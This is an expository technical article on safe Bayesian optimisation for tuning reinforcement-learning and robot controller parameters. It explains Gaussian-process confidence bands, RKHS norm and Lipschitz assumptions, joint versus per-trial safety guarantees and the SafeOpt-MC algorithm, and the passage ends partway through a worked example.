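# High-probability safety guarantees in safe Bayesian optimisation for tuning reinforcement learning policies

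## Tuning a policy on the real system and what a safety guarantee promises

Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for tuning a machine's controller by experiment while keeping every experiment safe. The controller follows a policy, a rule that determines the machine's next action from what it senses. A few numbers, the policy parameters a, set how the policy behaves, for example how hard a drone corrects an error in its position and how strongly it damps its speed. An engineer without an accurate model of the machine can find good values only by running it. Each run, or trial, takes time and wears out hardware, so the method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. It picks only parameters that are safe according to the model.

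The task is a special case of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its policy by acting and receiving rewards. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used Bayesian optimisation to tune robots and control systems on hardware, and classifies the task as episodic, model-free policy search. An established controller structure already handles the machine's dynamics, which typically leaves fewer than ten parameters to tune, compared with the thousands or millions of weights in a neural network. Tens of trials may then be enough, but the tuned policy can never be better than the chosen structure allows. The safe version of the problem dates from 2015, when Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published SafeOpt, the algorithm that most later work builds on.

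### The problem, with a robot and a pillar

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, state the problem in the form that robotics has mostly used since:

maximise f(a) over all a in A, subject to g_i(a) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, q.

Here A is the set of candidate parameters, f(a) is the return (the expected performance of the policy with parameters a), and each g_i is a constraint function that must stay at or above zero. If the requirement is a threshold other than zero, we subtract that threshold from g_i. The constraints apply to every trial, so g_i(a_n) ≥ 0 must hold for all n, where a_n is the setting tried at trial n.

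Suppose a wheeled robot has to drive past a pillar to a charging dock, and two gains need tuning. The return is higher for a quicker, more accurate drive. For the constraint, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest the smallest distance to the obstacle along the path, so g(a) is the robot's clearance at its closest approach. If the clearance counts as negative when the path cuts into the pillar, g can fall below zero.

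Both f and g are unknown beforehand. If g were known, one could exclude the unsafe gains and optimise over the rest. A trial with parameters a returns the noisy values f(a) + ω_0 and g_i(a) + ω_i. The theorems assume that the noise has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution of a given width.

Constrained Bayesian optimisation is an older problem than safe Bayesian optimisation. It is also less strict, because only the final answer has to satisfy the unknown constraints. A trial that breaks one is undesirable, but it helps to locate the boundary. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, distinguish feasibility constraints, which can be broken without serious consequences, from safety constraints, where a violation may wreck the equipment or kill someone. They allow the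 optimiser a limited number of failures, after which it has failed and must stop, and in the strict version of safe optimisation that number is zero.

The right version depends on the pillar. If it is padded and the robot is slow, a few collisions are acceptable in exchange for faster learning. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) say in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that where a crash does no damage, a method that tolerates crashes explores more boldly and can end with a better policy. If the pillar is a glass case with something valuable in it, no collisions are acceptable. The optimiser's own settings then have to be right before the first trial, because the engineer cannot adjust them by watching how often the robot crashes.

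### Why safety needs smoothness

No algorithm can solve this problem without further assumptions, as Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) state in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. Suppose the robot has driven with a thousand different pairs of gains and cleared the pillar by a metre every time. For any untried pair a′, one possible function g agrees with all thousand results and equals plus one metre at a′, while another also agrees with them but equals minus one metre at a′. If the second function is the true one, an algorithm that tries a′ will hit the pillar. But if the algorithm refuses a′ for this reason, it must refuse every untried setting, so it never learns anything new.

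The search starts from two pieces of prior knowledge. One is the safe seed, S_0, a set of parameters that the engineer knows to be safe before tuning. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a simulation or domain knowledge can often supply such parameters, though these usually perform poorly. The other is a limit on how abruptly g can change between neighbouring settings.

The simplest such limit is a Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which the function can change as its input changes:

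|g(a) − g(a′)| ≤ L · ‖a − a′‖.

If the clearance can change by at most 2 m per unit of gain, and the robot is certain to clear the pillar by 0.5 m at a, then every setting within 0.25 units of a is safe. When measurements are noisy, the method replaces the true clearance with a lower bound l(a) that holds with high probability. A new setting a′ counts as safe when l(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0 for some a already in the safe set, where L is the assumed maximum rate of change (2 m per unit in this example). The robot can then test settings at the edge of the safe set, and if the clearance there is still good, the set grows again. If L is too large, the search leaves out safe settings, and if it is too small, the search can admit unsafe ones.

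If two regions of good gains are separated by a band of gains that make the robot hit the pillar, no sequence of safe steps leads from one region to the other. The global optimum may therefore be out of reach for every safe method. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) instead aims for the best parameter reachable from the safe seed by evaluating only safe parameters. Claims of near-optimality in this field refer to this reachable optimum.

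### The Gaussian process

The Lipschitz rule needs a lower bound on g, which a noisy measurement alone does not provide. Nearly all methods get this bound from a Gaussian process, a model that gives a mean and an uncertainty for an unknown function at every input. It treats the function's values as random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(a, a′) gives the covariance between the values at inputs a and a′. Common kernels shrink as the two inputs move apart, so a measurement gives a lot of information about nearby settings and hardly any about distant ones.

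Suppose the robot has made n trials at a_1, …, a_n and measured the clearances y = (y_1, …, y_n). With a prior mean of zero and normal noise of variance σ², the model's mean and variance at any setting a are

μ_n(a) = k_n(a)ᵀ (K_n + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

σ_n²(a) = k(a, a) − k_n(a)ᵀ (K_n + σ²I)⁻¹ k_n(a).

K_n is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the tried settings, k_n(a) is the vector of kernel values between a and each tried setting, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past measurements. The variance is the prior value k(a, a) minus an amount that depends on which settings were tried but not on the measurements.

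A small calculation shows how such a model can classify an untried setting as safe. Suppose the clearance has a prior standard deviation of 0.5 m, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the first trial measures 0.6 m. At the tried setting, the mean is then 0.52 m and the standard deviation 0.19 m, so a band of two standard deviations has its lower edge at 0.15 m and the setting counts as safe. At a neighbouring setting whose clearance has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, the mean is 0.47 m and the standard deviation 0.27 m. The lower edge is at −0.08 m, so the robot may not try this setting yet. A second run at the original setting that again measures 0.6 m raises the neighbour's lower edge to exactly zero, and a third raises it to 0.03 m, so the robot may now try the neighbouring setting even though it has never driven with it.

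The factor of two in this example was arbitrary. The number of standard deviations in the band is called the confidence multiplier, β_n^(1/2), and the hard part of the theory is choosing it so that the band contains the function.

That choice depends on what one assumes about g. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) considers two assumptions. The Bayesian one is that the function is a random draw from the same Gaussian process used as the model. The other treats the function as fixed and unknown, and assumes only that it is not too complex relative to the kernel.

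The norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) measures a function's complexity. An RKHS is a space of functions built by adding weighted copies of the kernel centred at different inputs. Fiedler and colleagues describe the RKHS norm, for a large class of kernels, as a generalised energy that penalises high-frequency behaviour. For example, if the kernel gives two settings a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9, a function that equals 1 at both needs a norm of at least 1.03, while a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other needs at least 4.47. An upper limit B on the norm therefore excludes sudden dips, including the function that dropped to minus one metre at an untried setting next to many good ones. With a continuously differentiable kernel, a bounded norm also implies Lipschitz continuity. An engineer can choose a value for L more easily than for B, because L is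 a slope in metres per unit of gain and B has no such everyday interpretation.

### What the probability refers to

The safety half of the theorem that Berkenkamp and colleagues prove has the form

P[ g_i(a_n) ≥ 0 for all i and all n ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user picks δ, for instance 0.05. Since g is fixed, it may not be obvious what is random here. The answer is the measurement noise. Noise in the early trials steers the choice of later ones, so the sequence a_1, a_2, … would come out differently if one repeated the whole tuning session on the same robot. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of such repeated sessions would contain an unsafe trial. Berkenkamp and colleagues stress that they place no probability distribution on the function. An adversary could choose it, provided its norm stays within the bound.

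Under the Bayesian reading, the probability also ranges over the function, which makes the guarantee weaker for any particular robot. In a large fleet whose constraint functions follow the prior, a 95% guarantee would allow 5% of the robots to crash in every session, as long as the others never do. An engineer who owns one robot would prefer the guarantee for a fixed function, which covers each robot whose function meets the assumptions. Fiedler and colleagues regard the fixed function as the proper setting for SafeOpt, and they point out that the model's standard deviation then can't be used directly as an error bar. The standard deviation is a Bayesian quantity that describes the uncertainty at one input at a time, while the proof needs a band that holds at all inputs and all trials together.

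Neither reading covers the risk that the assumptions are false. If the true norm of g is larger than B, the 5% figure is no longer guaranteed, and choosing a different δ does not fix this. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) addresses this weakness. Its method needs no assumptions about the constraint function, but the user has to accept a nonzero rate of unsafe trials, though this rate can be small.

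### One trial or the whole run

Because the words "for all n" are inside the probability, the guarantee is joint, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in the whole run is unsafe. If they were outside, the guarantee would be per-trial. Each trial would be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and the risk would add up over the run.

If each of 100 independent trials carries a 5% risk of a safety violation, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. To hold the risk of the whole run to 5%, each trial can carry a risk of only about 0.05%. Trials in a real tuning session are not independent, because they all rely on the same model, and a model that is wrong about one setting tends to be wrong about nearby settings. The chance of a violation during the run can then be far below 99.4%, but a per-trial guarantee alone does not establish that. It only limits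 the risk of the whole run to the sum of the individual risks, which reaches 100% after twenty trials at 5%.

Papers do not always make clear which guarantee a practical version of an algorithm retains. Berkenkamp and colleagues do explain theirs. The multiplier from their theorem can be too cautious for experiments, so they consider a constant instead, which they say roughly corresponds to bounding the failure probability per iteration rather than over all iterations. They used the constant 2 in their drone experiments. A reader who sees such an experiment described as "safe with high probability" should not assume that the theorem's guarantee over all iterations applies.

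Some methods are designed for per-trial safety. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) derives a multiplier for what it calls step-wise probabilistic safety. When the required probability is below one half, the algorithm may accept a setting because the upper edge of the band is safe. This is reasonable when many settings are safe and a violation does little harm, but it would be reckless for the robot beside the glass case.

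A joint guarantee limits the chance that a session goes wrong at all, but not how badly it goes wrong. In the 5% of sessions where the confidence band fails somewhere, the algorithm has no built-in way to detect the failure and may return to the same unsafe region several times.

### An average that is safe, and a run that is not

The constraint g(a) ≥ 0 usually applies to an average over runs rather than to the robot's next drive. Two runs with identical gains differ because the robot starts from a slightly different spot or a wheel slips, and the model treats those differences as noise around g(a). Berkenkamp and colleagues say their noise term includes randomness in the initial conditions and random disturbances. In their first drone experiment, the noise came mostly from offsets in the starting position, because the sensors were accurate.

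Suppose the mean clearance at some setting is 0.2 m, and the clearance in single runs is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. This setting is comfortably safe by the definition, yet a run hits the pillar whenever its clearance falls more than one standard deviation below the mean, which happens in about 16% of runs. At a setting with g(a) = 0, which still counts as safe, half of all runs would hit, so the theorem can hold even while the robot collides repeatedly.

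Whether this matters depends on the source of the scatter. If the robot follows the same path every time and the 0.2 m is range sensor error, no run at this setting touches the pillar. If a gust or a slipping wheel moves the robot, the collisions are real. The Gaussian process formulas are the same in both cases.

Stenger and colleagues distinguish the model's variance for the underlying mean, σ_n²(a), from its variance for the next single observation, which is σ_n²(a) plus the noise variance. More data shrinks σ_n²(a) towards zero, but the variance for a single observation never falls below the noise variance. Their definition of safe Bayesian optimisation constrains the noisy outcome of each trial, which is what an engineer would want but is more than the theorem about g(a) guarantees.

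One remedy is for the engineer to subtract a margin from g and give the algorithm this stricter constraint. A margin of 0.66 m, or 3.3 standard deviations, keeps the risk of a collision at about 0.05% per run, and so near 5% over 100 runs. This only works if the spread is known, roughly normal far out in the tail, and similar at all settings. Stenger and colleagues caution that noise may not be constant in practice. A robot's clearance would probably vary more under aggressive gains than gentle ones, so the margin could be least adequate at the settings the tuning is moving towards. The margin is needed in addition to δ, which covers only the risk that the model is wrong about the mean.

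### How good the tuned policy is

An algorithm can stay safe by never leaving the safe seed, so the theorems also bound regret, the shortfall in return. Srinivas and colleagues define the regret of a single trial as r_n = f(a*) − f(a_n), where a* is the best parameter. The cumulative regret after N trials is R_N = r_1 + … + r_N. Simple regret is the shortfall f(a*) − f(â) of the policy â that the algorithm finally recommends. In safe optimisation, the fair benchmark for both is the reachable optimum rather than f(a*).

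If the best reachable return is 10 and five trials have true returns of 4, 5, 7, 6 and 9, the cumulative regret is 6 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 19. If the algorithm recommends the last setting, the simple regret is 1. Simple regret usually matters more for the robot, because the recommended gains stay in use for months after the tuning session ends. Cumulative regret matters more when the system is already doing useful work during the search, as in choosing which advertisements to show, one of the examples that Srinivas and colleagues give.

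The best of the first N trials is no further from the optimum than the average trial, so if the average regret R_N/N shrinks to zero, the search must eventually try a nearly optimal setting. Because noise makes it unclear which trial that was, Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend the setting in the safe set with the highest lower bound on its return. They prove that after a finite number of trials, this setting's return is within a chosen error ε of the best return among the parameters that one could certify as safe, starting from the safe seed, if one knew the constraints to within ε. This result and the safety of every trial hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

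## Error bands that hold for every parameter and trial (2010–2017)

The safety of every trial and the quality of the final policy both follow from one inequality. It puts a band around the model's mean, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true function stays inside the band at every setting and every trial. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat the return and the constraints together by stacking them into one function h(a, i), which equals f(a) for i = 0 and g_i(a) for i = 1, …, q. The inequality is then

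|h(a, i) − μ_{n−1}(a, i)| ≤ β_n^(1/2) σ_{n−1}(a, i) for all a, all i and all n ≥ 1.

The subscript is n − 1 because the algorithm has to choose trial n using data from earlier trials. If the band holds, its lower edge is a true lower bound on each constraint, so an algorithm that builds its safe set from lower edges never tries an unsafe setting. The safety proof is probabilistic only because the band might not hold. The index i matters mainly for counting measurements, and most formulas below omit it.

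### A function drawn at random

The band is easy to prove if the function is a random draw from the same Gaussian process that serves as the model. Srinivas and colleagues start with a finite set of |A| candidate settings. Given the first n − 1 measurements, the value h(a) at any one setting is normally distributed around μ_{n−1}(a), and the chance that it lies more than β^(1/2) standard deviations away is at most e^(−β/2). The sum of these chances over all settings and all trials stays below δ if

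β_n = 2 ln(|A| π² n² / (6δ)).

The factor n² makes the risk allowed at each trial shrink fast enough that the total over infinitely many trials stays finite. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the multiplier β_n^(1/2) is 4.56 at the first trial and 6.26 at the hundredth, compared with 1.96 for one setting at one trial. The error bands still hold when the algorithm chooses settings based on earlier results, because the earlier measurements determine those choices and the normal distribution of h(a) already takes both into account.

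This argument fails for a fixed function, which has no probability distribution. Treating the fixed function as one possible draw from the Gaussian process does not help, because such draws have infinite RKHS norm with probability one. Each draw is a sum of infinitely many independent components, and each component adds 1 on average to the squared norm. On a grid of 1,000 settings, a typical draw has a norm of about 32, and the norm keeps growing as the grid gets finer. Functions with norm below B therefore have probability zero under the prior, so a statement true of 95% of draws could be false for every function with norm below B. Srinivas and colleagues prove a separate theorem for each assumption and note that neither assumption contains the other.

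Their band for a fixed function was the first of its kind. It needs noise that never exceeds a known limit σ, and its multiplier comes from

β_n = 2B² + 300 γ_n ln³(n/δ),

where γ_n is the information gain, a measure of how much n measurements can reveal about the function. The proof is an induction. If the band has held so far, the next noise value can move the model's error only by a limited amount, and the failure probabilities of all the trials add up to at most δ. With B = 2, γ_n = 10 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier at trial 20 is about 803. A robot with a band of that width would practically never leave its safe seed. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls the bound "quite loose".

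### Splitting the error

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a much narrower band. Let λ be the noise variance that the model uses in its formulas, which need not equal the true one. Write h_{1:n} for the true values at the tried settings and ε_{1:n} for the noise in the measurements. The error of the model's mean then splits into two parts:

μ_n(a) − h(a) = [k_n(a)ᵀ(K_n + λI)⁻¹ h_{1:n} − h(a)] + k_n(a)ᵀ(K_n + λI)⁻¹ ε_{1:n}.

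The bracketed term is the error the model would have if the measurements contained no noise. It is nonzero because the model has data from only n settings and shrinks its estimates towards zero to allow for noise. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by B σ_n(a). This step involves no probability, and it is the only place where the proof uses the norm bound.

The remaining part is due to noise, and the same inequality limits it to

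σ_n(a) · λ^(−1/2) · √( ε_{1:n}ᵀ K_n (K_n + λI)⁻¹ ε_{1:n} ).

The setting a appears only in σ_n(a). The square root is a random number that does not depend on a, so one bound on it covers the whole parameter range. The proof therefore needs no grid or sum over candidates, and it also works when the gains vary continuously.

Suppose, for example, that the prior variance is 1, λ is 1 and the robot has measured one setting once. The model's variance at that setting is ½ and its mean is half the measurement, so the error is −h/2 + ε/2. With B = 2, the value h lies between −2 and 2, so the first term is at most 1 in size, while the formula's bound on it is B σ_1 = 1.41. The formula's bound on the noise term is |ε|/2, which is exact.

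### Why the band survives choices based on earlier data

The remaining step is to bound the random number under the square root. The algorithm's choices could complicate this, because safe optimisation constantly uses earlier readings to decide what to measure next. Suppose the true clearance at some setting is zero and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The robot drives once and, if the reading is negative, drives again and averages the two. Although each reading is unbiased, this estimate is too high by 4 cm on average, because only negative first readings are averaged with a second one.

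The proof copes with this by means of a condition on the noise. Noise is conditionally R-sub-Gaussian if, for every real number s,

E[exp(s ε_n) | all earlier trials and the choice of a_n] ≤ exp(s²R²/2).

Mean-zero noise meets the condition if it is normal with standard deviation R or if it always stays between −R and R. The condition requires only that the noise has mean zero and thin tails once the algorithm has chosen a_n, however it made that choice.

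Now take any function g that does not depend on the data and define

M_n = exp( Σ ε_s g(a_s) − (R²/2) Σ g(a_s)² ), with both sums running over s = 1, …, n.

M_n behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on each noise value. The gambler sets the stake g(a_n) after learning a_n but before learning ε_n, and the second sum subtracts enough for each bet that the game never favours the gambler. Expected wealth therefore never rises above 1, whatever rule picks the settings. For such a process, called a non-negative supermartingale, the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times the starting money. This bound covers the whole session, so the proof does not have to add up risks over trials.

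One function g gives only one weighted sum of the noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan average M_n over many functions, drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel k. They use the draws only as a device in the proof, and h itself stays fixed. The average is again a non-negative supermartingale, and for R = 1 it equals

det(I + K_n)^(−1/2) · exp( ½ ε_{1:n}ᵀ K_n (K_n + I)⁻¹ ε_{1:n} ).

The exponent contains the very number that needs a limit. With probability at least 1 − δ the average stays below 1/δ throughout, and taking logarithms gives, for general R,

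ε_{1:n}ᵀ K_n (K_n + I)⁻¹ ε_{1:n} ≤ R² [ 2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K_n) ] for all n.

This is a self-normalised inequality, so called because the matrix K_n, which depends on the settings tried, sets both the scale of the noise term and its limit. One complication remains. If the algorithm tries a setting twice, K_n has no inverse, which this argument requires. Chowdhury and Gopalan get round this by adding a little artificial randomness to the average and setting λ = 1 + 2/T for a session of T trials, at the price of an extra 1 in the result:

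β_n^(1/2) = B + R √( 2(γ_{n−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

*On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) points out that Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis already contained a more or less equivalent inequality, which the central papers on the problem, including Chowdhury and Gopalan's, had not cited. Fiedler and colleagues derive from the thesis a band that needs neither the extra 1 nor a particular λ:

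β_n^(1/2) = B + (R/√λ) √( 2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K_{n−1}/λ) ).

In all these formulas, R must cover the noisiest setting, so the band is wider than necessary wherever the noise is weaker. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves an inequality that partly replaces R with a bound on the noise variance, updated from trial to trial.

### Information gain

The determinant has a meaning of its own. If the model were right, ½ ln det(I + K_n/λ) would be the mutual information between the n measurements and the function, that is, the reduction in uncertainty about the function that the measurements bring. It depends on which settings the robot tried but not on what it measured. The information gain γ_n is the largest value that any choice of n settings can give:

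γ_n = max ½ ln det(I + K_n/λ).

With a prior variance of 1 and λ = 1, one measurement gives an information gain of 0.35. A second measurement raises the total to 0.55 if it is at the same setting and to 0.69 if it is at an uncorrelated one. Ten measurements give a total of 1.20 at one setting and 3.47 at ten uncorrelated settings.

An engineer who wants to know the multiplier before the session has to use γ_n. Computing γ_n exactly requires finding the n most informative settings, which is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known. Srinivas and colleagues show that a greedy rule comes close. It repeatedly picks the setting with the largest σ_n(a), which requires no trials, and γ_n is at most 1.58 times the information gain from the settings it picks. During the session, the engineer can replace γ_n with the information actually gained, and Berkenkamp and colleagues confirm that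 the safety result still holds. This value is never larger than γ_n, and it is much smaller if the robot has often returned to the same settings.

How fast γ_n grows depends on the kernel. For two settings a distance r apart, the squared exponential kernel with unit variance is

k(a, a′) = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

where the length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two settings can be and still have similar values. The Matérn kernels add a parameter ν for roughness. Small values of ν allow rough functions, and as ν grows the kernel approaches the squared exponential. With d parameters to tune, Srinivas and colleagues prove that γ_n grows no faster than

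- (ln n)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel,
- n^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) · ln n for Matérn kernels with ν > 1.

Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, tightened the upper bound on γ_n for Matérn kernels to match the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) gives the new rate as n^(d/(2ν+d)) · (ln n)^(2ν/(2ν+d)). Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains of their drone with ν = 3/2, for which the exponent of n falls from 2/3 to 2/5. With ten parameters and the same kernel, it falls only from 0.97 to 0.77, so γ_n still grows almost in proportion to the number of trials. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that regret bounds worsen most when a rough kernel is used in many dimensions.

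### What makes the band wide

Berkenkamp and colleagues adapt Chowdhury and Gopalan's band to several constraints. Each trial yields q + 1 measurements, one of the return and one of each constraint, and their multiplier is

β_n^(1/2) = B + 4σ √( γ_{(n−1)(q+1)} + 1 + ln(1/δ) ),

where σ is the noise level that the previous formulas call R. One B and one δ cover the return and all constraints together. For B = 2, σ = 0.1, an information gain of 10 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 3.50. A fifty times smaller risk, δ = 0.001, raises it only to 3.69, whereas doubling B to 4 raises it to 5.50.

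These values need caution because Berkenkamp and colleagues use the noise variance σ², here 0.01, in place of λ, while the theorem they build on needs λ slightly above 1. Fiedler and colleagues give its minimum requirement as λ ≥ 1. The units are also inconsistent. B has no unit and σ is in metres, so the multiplier would change if the engineer switched to centimetres. In the band from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, the noise term is instead multiplied by σ/√λ, which has no unit and equals 1 when λ = σ². The factor 4, in place of Chowdhury and Gopalan's √2, makes up for the difference only if σ is at least 0.35.

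| Formula, with σ = 0.1 and γ = 10 | B = 2, δ = 0.05 | B = 2, δ = 0.001 | B = 4, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | 3.50 | 3.69 | 5.50 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan, λ near 1 | 2.53 | 2.60 | 4.53 |
| Fiedler and colleagues, λ = σ² | 7.10 | 7.82 | 9.10 |

The last row uses γ as an upper bound on the determinant term. The rows compare formulas rather than sessions, because γ depends on λ. With unit prior variance, reaching γ = 10 takes at least 29 measurements when λ = 1, but can take as few as five when λ = 0.01.

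In every row, the assumed norm bound B affects the band's width far more than the chosen risk δ, because B enters the multiplier in full and δ only through the square root of a logarithm. In the last row, doubling B widens the band as much as lowering δ from 0.05 to about one in four million.

A wider band requires more trials. In the earlier example of a robot that measures a clearance of 0.6 m on every run, a multiplier of 2 brought the lower edge of the band above zero after one run. A multiplier of 7.10 takes six runs, 7.82 takes seven, and 9.10 takes ten. An engineer can therefore be strict about δ without adding many trials. Choosing B is harder, because a large value adds more trials and a value that is too small is unsafe. This difficulty became the focus of work in 2024 and 2025.

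A band that is too narrow does less harm in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where the optimiser may settle on a worse setting. Srinivas and colleagues found by cross-validation that their algorithm did better with β_n at a fifth of its theoretical value, and Chowdhury and Gopalan also used cross-validation to set γ to 1 in an experiment on temperature sensors. In safe optimisation, tuning the band this way removes the guarantee that the robot will avoid the pillar.

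### From a norm bound to a Lipschitz constant

The norm bound also limits how steep the function can be. In an RKHS, the value of a function at a setting is its inner product with the kernel centred there, h(a) = ⟨h, k(a, ·)⟩. The difference between two values is therefore ⟨h, k(a, ·) − k(a′, ·)⟩, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|h(a) − h(a′)| ≤ B · d_k(a, a′), with d_k(a, a′)² = k(a, a) + k(a′, a′) − 2k(a, a′).

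The quantity d_k is a distance that the kernel defines, small for settings with strongly correlated values. For the squared exponential kernel with unit variance,

d_k² = 2(1 − exp(−r²/(2ℓ²))) ≤ r²/ℓ²,

because 1 − e^(−x) is never larger than x. Hence |h(a) − h(a′)| ≤ (B/ℓ) r, and B/ℓ is a valid Lipschitz constant. If the prior standard deviation is κ instead of 1, the constant becomes Bκ/ℓ. With B = 2, κ = 0.5 m and a length-scale of half a unit of gain, the clearance can change by at most 2 m per unit.

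Rougher kernels allow steeper functions. The same calculation for the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 gives √3 · B/ℓ. For ν = 1/2 it gives no Lipschitz constant, because d_k shrinks only like the square root of r, so the slope between two settings can grow without limit as they get closer. This is why Berkenkamp and colleagues ask for a continuously differentiable kernel.

A function can have a Lipschitz constant without having a finite norm. Suppose the robot always follows the same path for the same gains. As the gains change, the point on the path closest to the pillar can jump from one part of the path to another, and g has a kink at such a jump. The slope stays bounded on both sides, so a Lipschitz constant still exists. But every function with a finite norm under the squared exponential kernel is infinitely differentiable, so no finite B is large enough for this g.

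## SafeOpt and the first safe tuning of robots (2015–2016)

SafeOpt uses an error band and a Lipschitz constant to determine which settings a machine may try next. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) designed it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* for a single unknown function f that serves as both return and constraint. Every trial has to satisfy f(a_n) ≥ h for a fixed threshold h. This suits a film recommender, which should never suggest a film that the user strongly dislikes. It suits a robot less well, because a controller with high gains can follow its path with a small average error and still overshoot or command more than the motors can deliver.

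Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore gave each constraint its own function g_i and named the extended algorithm SafeOpt-MC, for multiple constraints. The original SafeOpt is the special case with one constraint, g(a) = f(a) − h.

### One iteration

SafeOpt-MC works on a finite set A of candidate settings, usually a grid. Before trial n, it updates the bands. For each function, the Gaussian process gives an interval

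Q_n(a, i) = [ μ_{n−1}(a, i) ± β_n^(1/2) σ_{n−1}(a, i) ],

and the algorithm intersects it with all earlier intervals for the same setting, C_n(a, i) = C_{n−1}(a, i) ∩ Q_n(a, i). The ends of C_n are the lower bound l_n^i(a) and the upper bound u_n^i(a). At the start, C_0 is [0, ∞) for every constraint at the seed settings and the whole real line elsewhere. An unlucky measurement can pull the model's mean down, but because of the intersection the lower bounds never fall, so the safe set never shrinks. The intersection does not raise the failure probability, because a function that lies in every Q_n also lies in every C_n.

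Next, the algorithm enlarges the safe set by the Lipschitz rule:

S_n = ⋂_i ⋃_{a ∈ S_{n−1}} { a′ ∈ A : l_n^i(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0 }.

A setting a′ must pass the test for every constraint, but each test may rely on a different nearby setting a. For example, a trial on one side of a′ may show that the robot clears the pillar, and a trial on the other side may show that its motors stay within their limits.

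Many safe settings are not worth a trial. Schreiter et al. (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, developed a method in the same year that explores safely, with an upper bound on the probability of failure, but does not optimise. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that picking the most uncertain setting in the whole safe set, as such a method would, wastes trials on parts of the function that do not matter for the optimum. SafeOpt-MC considers only two kinds of setting. The possible maximisers are those whose return could still be the best:

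M_n = { a ∈ S_n : u_n^f(a) ≥ max l_n^f(a′) over all a′ in S_n }.

The expanders G_n are the safe settings where a good result could make the safe set grow. A safe setting a belongs to G_n if some a′ outside S_n satisfies u_n^i(a) − L‖a − a′‖ > 0 for at least one constraint i. This is the Lipschitz rule with the upper bound in place of the lower one.

Finally, the algorithm tries the most uncertain setting in either set:

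a_n = the a in G_n ∪ M_n with the largest w_n(a, i) over all i, where w_n(a, i) = u_n^i(a) − l_n^i(a).

The trial gives one measurement of the return and one of each constraint, and the cycle starts again. Because the rule compares widths across functions, its choice depends on their units. It would always rank a band 2 seconds wide on the return above a band 0.5 metres wide on the clearance. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each width by the prior standard deviation of its function, or rescaling the data.

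Bands are usually widest at the edge of the safe set, so the algorithm spends nearly all its early trials exploring. Once measurements near the edge come close to the limits, it alternates between exploring and refining the best settings. The engineer can stop when the largest width in G_n ∪ M_n falls below a chosen accuracy ε.

### Why every certified setting is safe

Suppose the bands hold, L is a valid Lipschitz constant for every constraint, and every setting in the seed is safe. Then every setting in every S_n is safe. The proof is by induction. S_0 is safe by assumption. Now suppose that S_{n−1} is safe and take any a′ in S_n. For each constraint i, the rule for the safe set provides a setting z in S_{n−1} such that

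0 ≤ l_n^i(z) − L‖z − a′‖ ≤ g_i(z) − L‖z − a′‖ ≤ g_i(a′).

The inequalities follow, from left to right, from the rule, the band and the Lipschitz constant. So a′ is safe. Since the algorithm only tries settings in S_n, every trial is safe if all the bands hold together, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

The chain of inequalities uses only the lower bound on g_i(z), so it does not require z to be safe. The earlier sets must still be safe because the robot collects its data there. If the seed includes an unsafe setting, the proof fails immediately, both because the robot may try that setting and because C_0 then contains a false lower bound.

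The safety proof places no condition on how the algorithm chooses points within S_n. The maximisers and expanders matter only for the other half of the theorem, on how close the search gets to the reachable optimum.

### How far one measurement reaches

Take a single parameter and a single function that serves as return and constraint, with a threshold of zero. The kernel is squared exponential with a length-scale of 0.2, the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot tries the seed setting a = 0 and measures g = 1. At a distance r from the seed, the model then gives

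μ(r) = k(r)/1.01 and σ²(r) = 1 − k(r)²/1.01, with k(r) = exp(−12.5 r²).

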